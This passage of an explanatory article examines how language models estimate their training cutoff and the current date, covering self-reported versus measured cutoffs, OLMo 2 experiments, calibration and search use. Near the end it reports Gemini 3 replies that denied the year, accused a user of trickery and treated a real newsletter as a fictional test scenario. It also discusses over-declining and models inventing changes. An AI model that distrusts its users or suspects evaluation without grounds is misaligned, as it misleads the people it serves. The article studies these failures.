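| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | Sep 2023 | Dec 2023 |
| Grok-3 | Nov 2024 | Dec 2024 | Oct 2023 |
| Grok-4 | Nov 2024 | Jan 2025 | Oct 2023 |
| Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2025 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | none | Jul 2024 | Sep 2023 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | none | Jul 2024 | Oct 2023 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | none | Jul 2024 | Jul 2024 |
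| Mistral Medium 3 | none | Jul 2024 | Dec 2023 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | none | Jul 2024 | Nov 2024 |

Grok-4's answer is about a year too early compared with either xAI's date or the fall in the model's scores, which began in late 2024. (The paper gives the answer as October 2023 in its table and November 2023 in its text.) GPT-OSS-120B's answer is two years before its scores fell and almost three years before OpenAI's date. For Sonnet 4, the paper uses the date through which Anthropic calls the model's knowledge reliable. The training data ran two months past that date, so the model's answer was 11 months before the end of its training data.

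For 21 of the 33 models that allow a comparison by month, the self-reported cutoff was earlier than the last measured fall in scores. For nine it was later, and for three it was the same month. Scores often fall before the training data end, so a self-reported date can be later than the fall without being later than the true cutoff. The developers' dates, available for 23 models, are a better basis for comparison. For 17 of these models, the self-reported date was earlier than the developer's, by a median of 13 months. For the other six, it was the same month. The 17 models come from seven developers, so the error isn't specific to one company's training.

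The models in the table are all from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a similar table for models released in 2026. The online edition by Pęzik and colleagues gives measured cutoffs for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but no self-reported ones. When Qian and colleagues asked GPT-5 for its cutoff, it answered October 2024, a month after OpenAI's date. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered July 2024, and its knowledge of financial facts lasted into the third quarter of that year. Both answers are much more accurate than most in the table.

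An informal poll gives a less encouraging picture of some 2026 models, though it asked about the current year, not the cutoff. For its *AI Roundtable Poll*, the software company Opper asked ten models what year it was, apparently in March 2026. Five answered 2024, two answered 2025 and three answered 2026. Gemini 3 Flash answered 2024, citing the Paris Olympics, although its reported cutoff is January 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 2025, reasoning from its cutoff and the usual time before release. Two of the three correct models cited a date in the text they had received. The poll reports only one round of answers, so it is weak evidence about any particular model.

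### Where the dates come from

Models could be giving early dates because their training data contains less text about the months just before it ends, if their answers reflect the point where the amount of text drops. In the earlier example with invented numbers, where documents appear an average of 12 months after the event, a model's answer would be 13 months early if it reflected the point where text falls below 66% of the normal amount, which is plausible. For GPT-OSS-120B's error of 34 months, the threshold would have to be 94%, which is harder to believe.

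This explanation also implies that models with similar training data should make similar errors, but some of them give very different answers. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini have the same official cutoff, and their scores fell within a month of each other, yet their answers are two years apart. The scores of the three DeepSeek models all fell in July 2024, but only one model gave that month, while the other two gave dates nine or ten months earlier. Mistral Medium 3.1 gave a date eleven months later than Mistral Medium 3 did, although both scores fell in the same month. A model's answer can vary between attempts, as the two dates from Gemini 2.0 Flash show, so no single comparison is conclusive. Together, they suggest that something other than the amount of recent text determines the answer.

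Developers can teach a model its cutoff in post-training or include it in every conversation. *The Date You Didn't Set* examines chat templates, the code that formats a conversation for a model. Meta's Llama 3 template adds a line that gives the cutoff as December 2023. All three Llama 3 models that Pęzik and colleagues tested gave that month, although their scores had fallen between March and September, so they were probably repeating the line. The GPT-OSS template also has a cutoff line, but both GPT-OSS models gave September 2021. Either the test left the line out or the models didn't use it.

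September 2021 is a suspicious answer because it is the official cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. People have posted many ChatGPT conversations online, some of which include this date, and a later model trained on them could learn to repeat it. Developers also train models on text from other companies' models, which could have the same effect. In the full table, GPT-3.5 and four other models gave September 2021: the two GPT-OSS models, OpenChat 3.5, and Gemini 2.0 Flash (in one of its two answers).

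October 2023, GPT-4o's cutoff, is even more common. Five models from four other developers gave it as their own. For four of them, scores didn't fall until at least seven months after that date, so it was probably not their real cutoff. Some of these matches may be coincidences, since many models have cutoffs in the same few years. Nobody seems to have searched these models' training data for the copied sentences. Finding them there would be much stronger evidence than matching dates.

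### The year a model gives before and after fine-tuning

Ai2 has published versions of the OLMo 2 models from each stage of training, so researchers can look more closely at where such answers come from. Van Adrichem and colleagues used them to study the year a model states as the current one, a question closely related to the cutoff. They used ten prompts, giving base models unfinished text such as "Story: The year is" and post-trained models instructions to write the same story. The table gives each model's average year, the standard deviation across prompts and the probability the model assigned to its answer.

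| Model | Average stated year | Variation between prompts | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B after pretraining stage 1 | 2015 | 2.3 years | 4% |
| 7B after pretraining stage 1 | 2016 | 3.7 years | 5% |
| 1B after pretraining stage 2 | 2011 | 15.0 years | 6% |
| 7B after pretraining stage 2 | 2016 | 3.8 years | 6% |
| 1B after fine-tuning on conversations | 2023 | none | 60% |
| 7B after fine-tuning on conversations | 2023 | none | 53% |

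The base models don't consistently name the same year, and their averages are 7 to 12 years before the data end in December 2023. That is far too early for a shortage of text about the last few months to be the main cause. The age of the whole corpus is a more likely cause. A base model continues a text the way similar texts do, and people have written "the year is" in every year covered by the corpus, as well as in stories set in other times. Recent years are a small part of that mixture. The base models did learn roughly where their data end, since the tense they use after a year changes close to 2023, but they don't use this information when they name the year.

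Fine-tuning, the first step of post-training, fixed the answer at 2023, the most common year in the example conversations. To test whether those conversations caused the change, van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned the 1B model on altered versions of them. In some versions, they added a constant to every number from 1000 to 9999, so that 2023 became, for instance, 2223. The model then answered with almost exactly the shifted year.

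In another version, they removed every conversation containing a number of 1000 or more. The model still settled on the same year for every prompt that produced one, but that year was 2021, with a probability of only 19%. Learning to answer questions was therefore enough to make the answer consistent, but the model needed the years in the conversations to answer correctly, and without them it was two years early. A shortage of recent text could explain that error, as could ChatGPT answers copied into the pretraining data, since 2021 is also GPT-3.5's cutoff year.

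For base models, the evidence favors the overall age of the training text as the main explanation, with the thin final months contributing only a little. For assistants, it favors dates learned in post-training or supplied by a template. The experiment with shifted years shows this directly for a small model, and the pairs of models with similar knowledge but different answers are consistent with it. A model can learn an old date if its developer reuses conversations from an earlier project or another company's chatbot. Transcripts in the web text remain a plausible source of the September 2021 date that some models repeat. The thin text from the final months may matter most for assistants that have learned no date.

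### Attempts to change the year

Telling a model the year works better if the model has been fine-tuned on prompts that state the year. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave versions of the 1B model a system prompt that named a current year, and tried every year from 1900 to 2250. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model stated the right year in 50.7% of cases. A version fine-tuned on conversations that each began with a system prompt saying the year was 2023 stated the right year in 94.6% of cases, including years that did not appear in its fine-tuning prompts.

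The year implied by verb tense hardly changed. In the better version, it matched the prompt in 1.7% of cases (about six of 351). The implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever year the prompt named, so most of those matches probably occurred because the prompt named a year the model already favored. Newer models showed a similar gap between the stated and implied years. Qwen3.5-9B always stated the year in the prompt, but its verb tense matched that year only 1% of the time. The best result was 53%, for Qwen3.5-27B.

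The researchers also tried two ways of changing the model itself. One was the fine-tuning on shifted years. The other was to edit a small part of the weights, either to change the stated year or to change which tense goes with which year. The table gives both years after each change:

| Target year | Shifted fine-tuning: stated | Shifted fine-tuning: by tense | Edit for stated year: stated | Edit for stated year: by tense | Edit for tense: stated | Edit for tense: by tense |
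|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 | 2020 | 1988 | 2023 | 2023 | 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 | 2020 | 2005 | 2023 | 2023 | 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 | 2020 | 2008 | 2022 | 2023 | 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 | 2020 | 2017 | 2022 | 2022 | 2017 |
| 2029 | 2030 | 2029 | 2029 | 2022 | 2023 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 | 2040 | 2041 | 2020 | 2023 | 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 | 2050 | 2058 | 2022 | 2023 | 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 | 2022 | 2223 | 2020 | 2022 | 2223 |

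After shifted fine-tuning, the year implied by the model's verb tense matched the target for only one of the eight target years, 2029. It came close for 2041 and moved most of the way to 2058. For the four past targets and for 2223, it stayed near 2020, even though the edits had changed the year they were meant to change.

One reason may be that the two years depend on different processes inside the model. In the 7B model, when the researchers replaced a small part of the internal activity at the last token of a year with the matching activity from another year, the predicted tense changed to suit the other year. They found no comparable place for the stated year. When they disabled parts of the model, the parts that mattered differed between the prompts "What is the date today?" and "Current year:", and the first token of the prompt was often the most influential, even when it had nothing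 to do with time.

A date in the prompt can still be useful despite these results. The tense after "In 2025 there" is a narrow test, and a model that can state today's date can use it to work out how old an event is. But the date may not affect everything the model writes, just as a date in the system prompt often failed to get models to name the new Vietnamese provinces.

### Claims to know particular facts

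A model may also be wrong about whether it knows a particular fact. Qian and colleagues tested this with the dated financial facts in FinDendro. They first asked for each value with a plain multiple-choice question. In a separate prompt, they listed every value twice, once with the statement "I know this value" and once with a statement that the model didn't know it and was guessing. The table shows how often each model answered the plain questions correctly and how often it claimed to know the value. The last two columns split the answers to the plain questions by whether the model claimed to know the value.

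| Model | Right | Claimed to know | Right when it claimed to know | Right when it said it didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5 was right about 76% of the 1,340 facts that count toward the knowledge score, but it claimed to know only 38% of all 2,226 facts. The paper's other results imply that it claimed to know about 45% of those 1,340, still far below the 76% it got right.

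The 61% in the last column combines two periods. For facts up to September 2024, where GPT-5's measured knowledge ends, it answered correctly for 75% of the values it said it didn't know. For later facts, it was right 33% of the time, near the chance level of 27%. If GPT-5 either knows a value or guesses, and its guesses are right 33% of the time in both periods, it knew about 63% of the earlier values it said it didn't know (0.63 + 0.37 × 0.33 = 0.75). This estimate is probably too high, because GPT-5 can guess better in the earlier period if it remembers the months before and after.

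Some of these denials are reasonable. GPT-5 said it didn't know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then picked the right answer, $55.51. If it remembered only that the price was about $55, it could recognize the answer but not state it to the cent. It claimed to know 5% of all the share prices and answered 59% correctly. Claims and accuracy were much closer for Federal Reserve decisions, which have only three possible outcomes. The two small Qwen models instead claimed to know about 70% of the facts but did little better than chance.

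Llama 3.3's accuracy fell below the threshold after the second quarter of 2021, but it still claimed to know facts at more than half its earlier rate until the first quarter of 2023. The size of such gaps can depend on the threshold. When Qian and colleagues used one-third instead of one-half, Llama's gap stayed at six or seven quarters, while GPT-4o's grew from one quarter to six. A change in the mix of questions in 2021 may also partly explain Llama's early boundary. Still, its claims ended at about the time its scores on news questions dropped, so they may reflect how much the model knows about a period in general rather than whether it remembers the figure in the question.

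A date in the prompt can change these claims with little effect on accuracy. In another version of the test, Qian and colleagues asked for a prediction and told the model to assume that today was the last day of the month before the one in question. GPT-5's claims that it already knew the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. Llama's claims fell from 63% to zero, and its accuracy stayed at 41%. DeepSeek-V3.2's claims, however, rose from 37% to 46%. Denials aren't errors in themselves, because the models were told to treat the outcome as still in the future, but they don't make the answers real forecasts.

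Conversely, naming a later cutoff can bring out an answer that the model does not otherwise give. In the Biden–Xi example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, GPT-4o answered that there was no public record of a 2023 meeting until a system prompt gave its cutoff as November instead of October. The paper cautions that the correct date it then gave may have been a guess, because newspapers in October were already discussing a visit.

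Even if the stated cutoff was a guess, it affected whether GPT-4o answered at all, which also matters for measured cutoffs. In the test by Pęzik and colleagues, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.97 for October 2023 to 0.07 for November, and it declined 99% of the questions about events after that point. Such a sudden drop could mean that its training data stopped there, or that it had learned its official cutoff and declined questions about anything later. Repeating the November questions with a later cutoff in the system prompt would help distinguish these explanations, provided the testers also asked about invented events to measure how often the model makes up answers.

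## Making calibrated statements about recent facts

A user may ask about last month's news when the model has no search tool and no date in its instructions. The delay and recall curves described earlier can help the model estimate when its training data end, what today's date is, whether an event it doesn't remember happened, and whether a fact it remembers is still true.

### When the training data end

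Suppose a model recalls events from before 2025 at its usual rate, but events from the end of June 2025 at half that rate. June would be too early an estimate of the data end. In the earlier example with 1,000 eventual documents, recall falls to half its plateau 1.9 months before the data end, so the corrected estimate is late August.

The correction also needs a range, because nobody knows the delay or the recall curve well. If the average delay is 6 to 24 months and the model needs 100 to 400 documents for 50% recall, the correction is half a month to six months, and the data would end between mid-July and late December 2025.

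Past errors give a range that doesn't depend on invented numbers. In the test of remembered market movements, the published cutoffs of seven models ranged from a month earlier to eight months later than the measured ones. If an eighth model resembles these seven, the chance that its error falls within their range is 6 in 8, or 75%. That range would put the end of its training data between late May 2025 and late February 2026. The market test used a lower threshold of 10%, which should have made its errors smaller, so a correction of 1.9 months may be too little.

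The monthly verb-tense probe gives a similar range. For 12 of the 13 base models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested, the training data ended between four months before and about nine months after the estimated month. The median across all 13 was two months after the estimate.

One clearly recalled event can narrow the range of possible cutoff dates. If the model can recall a surprise resignation from September 2025, its training data can't end before then. Recalling the date of a September election doesn't help, because newspapers print such dates in advance.

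### What today's date is

Today's date is the date the training data ends plus the deployment gap. If the developer releases the model six months after the data ends and people use it evenly for a year, conversations take place 6 to 18 months after the data ends, with an average gap of 6 + 12/2 = 12 months. For data ending in late August 2025, the best single guess is late August 2026.

The lag between a model's cutoff and its release varies a lot. *How stale is your AI?* (Jozefiak, 2026) lists 20 models that were current in September 2026, ten of them with a published cutoff. If a cutoff given only as a month means the end of that month, the lag for those ten ranges from under two months for Claude Opus 5 to almost 13 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a median of just under five.

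Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, with training data through June, and has promised not to retire it before September 1, 2027. If use is spread evenly over that year, its conversations happen 2 to 14 months after the data end, and two-thirds of them are in 2027. Without a date in its prompt, the model's best guess at the year is therefore 2027, even though its training data contain no news from that year.

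A model's use may not be spread evenly over time. If use falls steadily to zero over a year as people switch to newer models, the average use comes four months after release instead of six. Use can also last longer than a year. Llama 4 was still on Jozefiak's list 17 months after its release and two years after its cutoff.

If these uncertainties are independent, their variances add. Standard deviations of three months for the data end, three for the lag and 3.5 for use spread evenly over a year give a combined standard deviation of √(9 + 9 + 12.25) = 5.5 months. The model in the example could then estimate that the current date is between March 2026 and February 2027, with about a two-in-three chance of being right.

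### What it means not to remember an event

Not remembering an event is evidence that it didn't happen, but only to the extent that the model would have remembered it. Let p be the chance that the event happened, before considering the model's memory, and r the chance that the model would recall it if it had. Bayes' rule gives

chance it happened, given no recall = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

If p is 10% and the model would recall half of such events, the chance that the event happened falls to 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%, when the model doesn't recall it. If the model would recall only one in ten, the chance falls only to 9.1%, so the lack of recall is almost no evidence that the event didn't happen.

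The earlier recall curve shows how this depends on the event's age and the amount of coverage. Every event in this table had a 10% chance of happening:

| Age at the data end | Recall, 1,000 eventual documents | Chance it happened if not recalled | Recall, 50 eventual documents | Chance it happened if not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 81% | 2.0% | 18% | 8.4% |
| 6 months | 66% | 3.6% | 9% | 9.2% |
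| 1 month | 29% | 7.4% | 2% | 9.8% |
| After the data end | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |

A model that answers "that didn't happen" whenever it remembers nothing about an event treats r as 100%. This is a reasonable shortcut for a supposed world war in the 1990s, but not for anything after the training data ends.

A user's statement that an event happened can be much stronger evidence than the event's absence from the model's training data. Suppose an event had a 1% chance of happening after the training data ends, and users are 100 times as likely to mention it if it happened as if it didn't. When a user mentions it, the odds that it happened rise from 1:99 to 100:99, or about even, so the model should neither accept nor deny the claim.

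Models sometimes remember events that never took place, so their memories of recent events also deserve some doubt. Suppose a model has false memories of 2% of the events that could have happened but didn't, and that each possible event had a 10% prior chance of happening. If the model remembers half of the real events, an event it remembers is 74% likely to be real. If it remembers only one in ten, the probability falls to 36%, because false memories then outnumber true ones.

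### Whether a remembered fact is still true

A model may correctly remember who ran a company when its data ended, but the company may have a new chief executive by the time a user asks. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, estimate the chance of such a change from how often the fact changed in the past:

chance of a change = 1 − exp(−ρ × years since the cutoff)

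Here ρ is the average number of changes per year. If a company replaces its chief executive every five years on average, ρ is 0.2, and the chance of a change within a year is 18%.

The 18% chance of an unnoticed change is too low, because coverage is thin in the months before the data end and the model may have missed a change then too. With the recall curve for 1,000 documents, the misses in the last year of data are equivalent to almost five extra months without news, which raises the chance to almost 25%. It is higher still if older text about the previous chief executive outweighs the newer text.

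A constant rate doesn't suit every fact. The chance that a president with a fixed term leaves office is small for most of the term and large after an election, so the model should use the election calendar. For facts without a known history, it can use a typical rate for the topic. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026), a study of when to reuse saved search results, sorts questions into five classes, from timeless facts to live traffic. It uses a half-life to measure how quickly information in a class goes out of date. With a half-life of three years, a fact has a 21% chance of having changed after one year.

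Elbadry and colleagues tested several warning signs that a fact has changed, using six models with up to 9 billion parameters and 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs and owners. To identify the facts that had changed, they compared the answer at each model's cutoff with the answer in April 2026. They scored the signs by AUROC, the probability that a fact that changed gets a higher warning score than one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

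Measures of the models' uncertainty and correctness scored between 0.49 and 0.56 on average, which makes sense because a model can be sure of an answer that was right when its data ended. The formula based on past changes scored 0.71, but only on the 92% of questions where the fact had changed at least once before the cutoff, and it gave no useful warning for the other 8%.

The best method was a probe, a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity. It scored between 0.80 and 0.93, depending on the model. A probe can't detect news the model never saw. The probe learned from examples labeled with what happened later, so it may have picked up signs that a change was likely, such as a long time in office. It did worse on facts that a large open training corpus rarely mentioned with a date. Probing also requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial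 models.

### Testing statements by the age of the event

*When Confidence Fails* (2026), a study of medical questions, describes a model as well calibrated when predictions made with probability p are right about p of the time. Testers can measure this with two scores:

- **Calibration error.** Group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.
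- **Brier score.** For each answer, square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), then average the squares. Lower is better.

An overall score can hide errors about recent events. Suppose a model gives 300 answers, 100 about events in each age group, and is always 80% confident:

| Age at the data end | Right | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score after recalibration |
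|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 2 years | 95% | 15 points | 0.070 | 0.048 |
| 6 months to 2 years | 85% | 5 points | 0.130 | 0.128 |
| Under 6 months | 60% | 20 points | 0.280 | 0.240 |
| All | 80% | 0 points | 0.160 | 0.138 |

The model seems perfectly calibrated overall because it is overconfident about recent events and underconfident about older ones, and these errors cancel out. Recalibration replaces its stated 80% confidence with its accuracy for each age group, which is 95%, 85% or 60%. The tester should measure these accuracies on one set of questions and check them on another, or the improvement will look larger than it is.

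Calibration depends on a question's topic as well as on how recent the facts are. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested two leading models and found that the usefulness of their stated confidence depended strongly on the subject area and the model family. Their confidence remained fairly reliable when the researchers translated questions into Marathi, an Indian language, but became much less reliable for local knowledge. A correction fitted to world news might therefore fail for a regional election.

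Separate corrections for every age and topic need a lot of questions. Measuring an accuracy near 50% to within 10 points takes about 100 questions, so ten topics and five age groups would take about 5,000. A tester with fewer can fit one formula to all of them:

corrected log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds + c × log(age) + topic adjustment

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The tester uses all the questions to estimate a, b and c, and can shrink the adjustment for a topic with few questions toward zero. Events that happened after the training data ends need a separate test, because they have no age at that date.

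Nobody seems to have published calibration figures broken down by how old an event was when the training data ended. Some studies of confidence deliberately leave out the relevant questions. *Shared Doubt* (2026) uses a language model to filter out time-sensitive questions because their recorded answers may no longer be right. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) doesn't cover claims whose truth changes over time.

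Studies of abstention, in which a model declines to answer, are more directly relevant. *AbstentionBench* (2025) includes questions about events after pretraining as one of six situations in which a model should abstain. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) examines whether models can learn to decline time-sensitive questions that have no answer. A good test of recent knowledge would also include both invented events and real events that a cautious model might deny, since a model that declines everything would otherwise look careful.

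### What developers tell their models

Developers can remove much of this guessing by putting the current date and the training cutoff in the system prompt. The prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) includes both and gives the end of June 2026 as the limit of reliable knowledge. It tells the model to answer as a highly informed person from that month would if talking to somebody from the current date. If a user asks who holds an office, the model should give its latest information, note that it may be outdated and suggest a web search. It should neither confirm nor deny claims about later events that it can't check.

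Anthropic has used this approach for years. The July 2024 prompt in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 3 系统提示* (2024) also compares the model to an informed person from its cutoff month, August 2023. The comparison is imperfect because an informed person in June 2026 would know that month's news better than news from two years earlier, while a model with a June 2026 cutoff usually knows it less well. Telling the model to be more careful about the last few months before its cutoff would fit the evidence better.

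The prompt also applies only in Claude's own apps, so developers who build on the model directly have to supply the date themselves. Even then, a date in the system prompt may not change the answers, as the tests with Vietnamese provinces showed.

Some prompts give the model a set answer. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, notes that the Opus 4.6 prompt included a statement that Donald Trump was the current president and had taken office on January 20, 2025. According to Willison, the model would otherwise deny that Trump was president, because of its cutoff and its knowledge of his false claim to have won the 2020 election. But by Anthropic's dates, the model's training data extended about seven months past the inauguration. Older text may have outweighed the newer text, so a later cutoff alone might not have prevented the error. Anthropic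 dropped the statement for Opus 4.7, whose reliable knowledge extends to January 2026.

Prewritten answers work only for errors that somebody has noticed, and they can go out of date. In its notice about the June 2026 export controls, Anthropic tells the model not to deny that the suspension happened. As Willison quotes it, the notice also says that things may have changed since and that the model should look for newer information when it can search.

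Developers can also train a model to give such answers, but in the OLMo 2 experiments, fine-tuning affected the year the model stated much more than it affected the verb tense the model used.

### Models that deny recent events

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025), the model's replies denied that the year was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model had no internet access at first and that its replies accused Karpathy of trickery. Once it could go online, its replies accepted the date and included an apology.

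*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar problem. The writer asked Gemini 3 Pro to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI. According to Google's summary of the model's reasoning, it treated the text as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". Both reports are anecdotes about one family of models, so they don't show how common such denials are.

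The estimates above suggest that a Gemini 3 model should have treated dates in late 2025 as unsurprising. Google DeepMind gives January 2025 as the cutoff for the Gemini 3 family, and a model with data through that month can't be in use in 2024. Even if the model's knowledge seemed to end in June 2024, adding a two-month correction and a typical five-month lag would put its release in early 2025, with most of its use after that.

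A stated date later than the end of the training data also isn't evidence that a conversation is a test or a story, because every real conversation takes place after that point. Models have some reason to be suspicious, since developers test them with invented scenarios, but their suspicion should be about the same whether the stated date is two months after the training data ends or ten.

A model can give a less one-sided response. In *What LLM models speculate about themselves when promtped to reason anthropically*, the blogger sphelps asked several models what they could infer about the world since their training. Claude Opus 4.7 took the date, May 9, 2026, from its system prompt. It expressed "medium-high" confidence that the date was real, noted that it could be in a test with a frozen date, and suggested checking a current headline.

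### Whether search makes this unnecessary

A model that can search the web still has to estimate whether its information is out of date to decide when to look up the date, an office-holder or last month's news. If it is highly confident in an outdated answer, it may not search. The low AUROC scores for uncertainty show that a model's uncertainty often fails to distinguish outdated answers from good ones.

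*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested this with 288 questions whose answers had changed after the models' cutoffs, such as who currently runs a company. The models, tested in August 2026, could search up to twice but were not told to. For comparison, a separate program always sent the question to Google and gave the model a summary of the top two results.

| Model | Searched | Right with its own search | Right with the separate program |
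|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 68% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% | 61% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 71% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.9% | 66% | 88% |

Every answer without a search was wrong, but most of GPT-5's errors came after a search. It got about 82 questions wrong and had not searched for 23 of them. Kale reviewed a sample of failed searches and found that the models often wrote poor queries or relied on outdated or weak sources. A wrong assumption about today's date could contribute to both problems, for example if a model adds last year's date to a query or mistakes an old article for a current one.

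The questions also made the need for a search fairly obvious by using the present tense and words such as "currently". Pęzik and colleagues warn that models with search may fail to recognize questions that depend on the date only implicitly. For example, a request for help with a software package may depend on a version released last month.

Kale also concludes that access to search makes models overconfident, but the published figures don't support this. On questions about older facts, GPT-5's calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.17 with search, while 90.7% of its answers were right. At that accuracy, even a model that was always 100% confident would have a calibration error of only 0.093. Either GPT-5 was also underconfident in many right answers, or the two figures cover different questions.

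Developers could avoid the problem by making the model search every time, and some come close. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces system prompts extracted from chatbots, one of which requires a search for any query that could benefit from up-to-date information. For example, the model has to check who the current president is before drawing a picture of them.

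For short questions about current affairs, this is probably the right policy. A search costs about one cent at the prices Kale lists. If the remembered answer has an 18% chance of being outdated and a search would always correct it, searching is worthwhile when an outdated answer would cost the user more than about six cents. But a long programming or research task can depend on hundreds of remembered facts, and checking them all would be slow, so the model has to choose which ones to check. In a simulation by Elbadry and colleagues, checking the 20% of answers with the highest warning scores found 63% of the outdated ones when the scores came from the probe, 49% when they came from past rates of change, and 45% when they came from a measure of the model's uncertainty.

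### The cost of overcorrecting

A model can also express too much doubt about what it learned in training. If it warns that its information may be outdated whenever it names a capital city, users will learn to ignore the warning when it matters. Declining to answer can also withhold correct information, since GPT-5 often picked the right value for financial facts it said it didn't know.

A model should be more cautious when errors do more harm. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one point and declining scores zero, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer loses four points, it should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. Anthropic publishes a test that counts right, wrong and declined answers separately on 41 subjects, without search. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than Sonnet 5 but also slightly more wrong ones, and scored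 better when Anthropic weighed right answers against wrong ones. Splitting these results by the date of the event would show whether a model is too cautious about old facts and too confident about new ones.

Pressure to be up to date can also lead models to invent changes. Two models, for example, moved Vietnamese wards to neighboring provinces although the wards had not changed. Pęzik and colleagues note that some models that state too early a cutoff still make up events from long after their data end.

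Setting the estimated end of the training data too late can cause the denials that the correction is meant to prevent. Suppose a model's data end in August 2025 but it estimates that they end in February 2026. A user asks about a late-August event that had a 10% chance of happening and would have been well covered. The model does not recall the event. It puts the chance that it would have recalled such an event at 66%, so it lowers the probability that the event happened to 3.6%. But the model had almost no chance of recalling the event, so its estimate should have stayed close to 10%.
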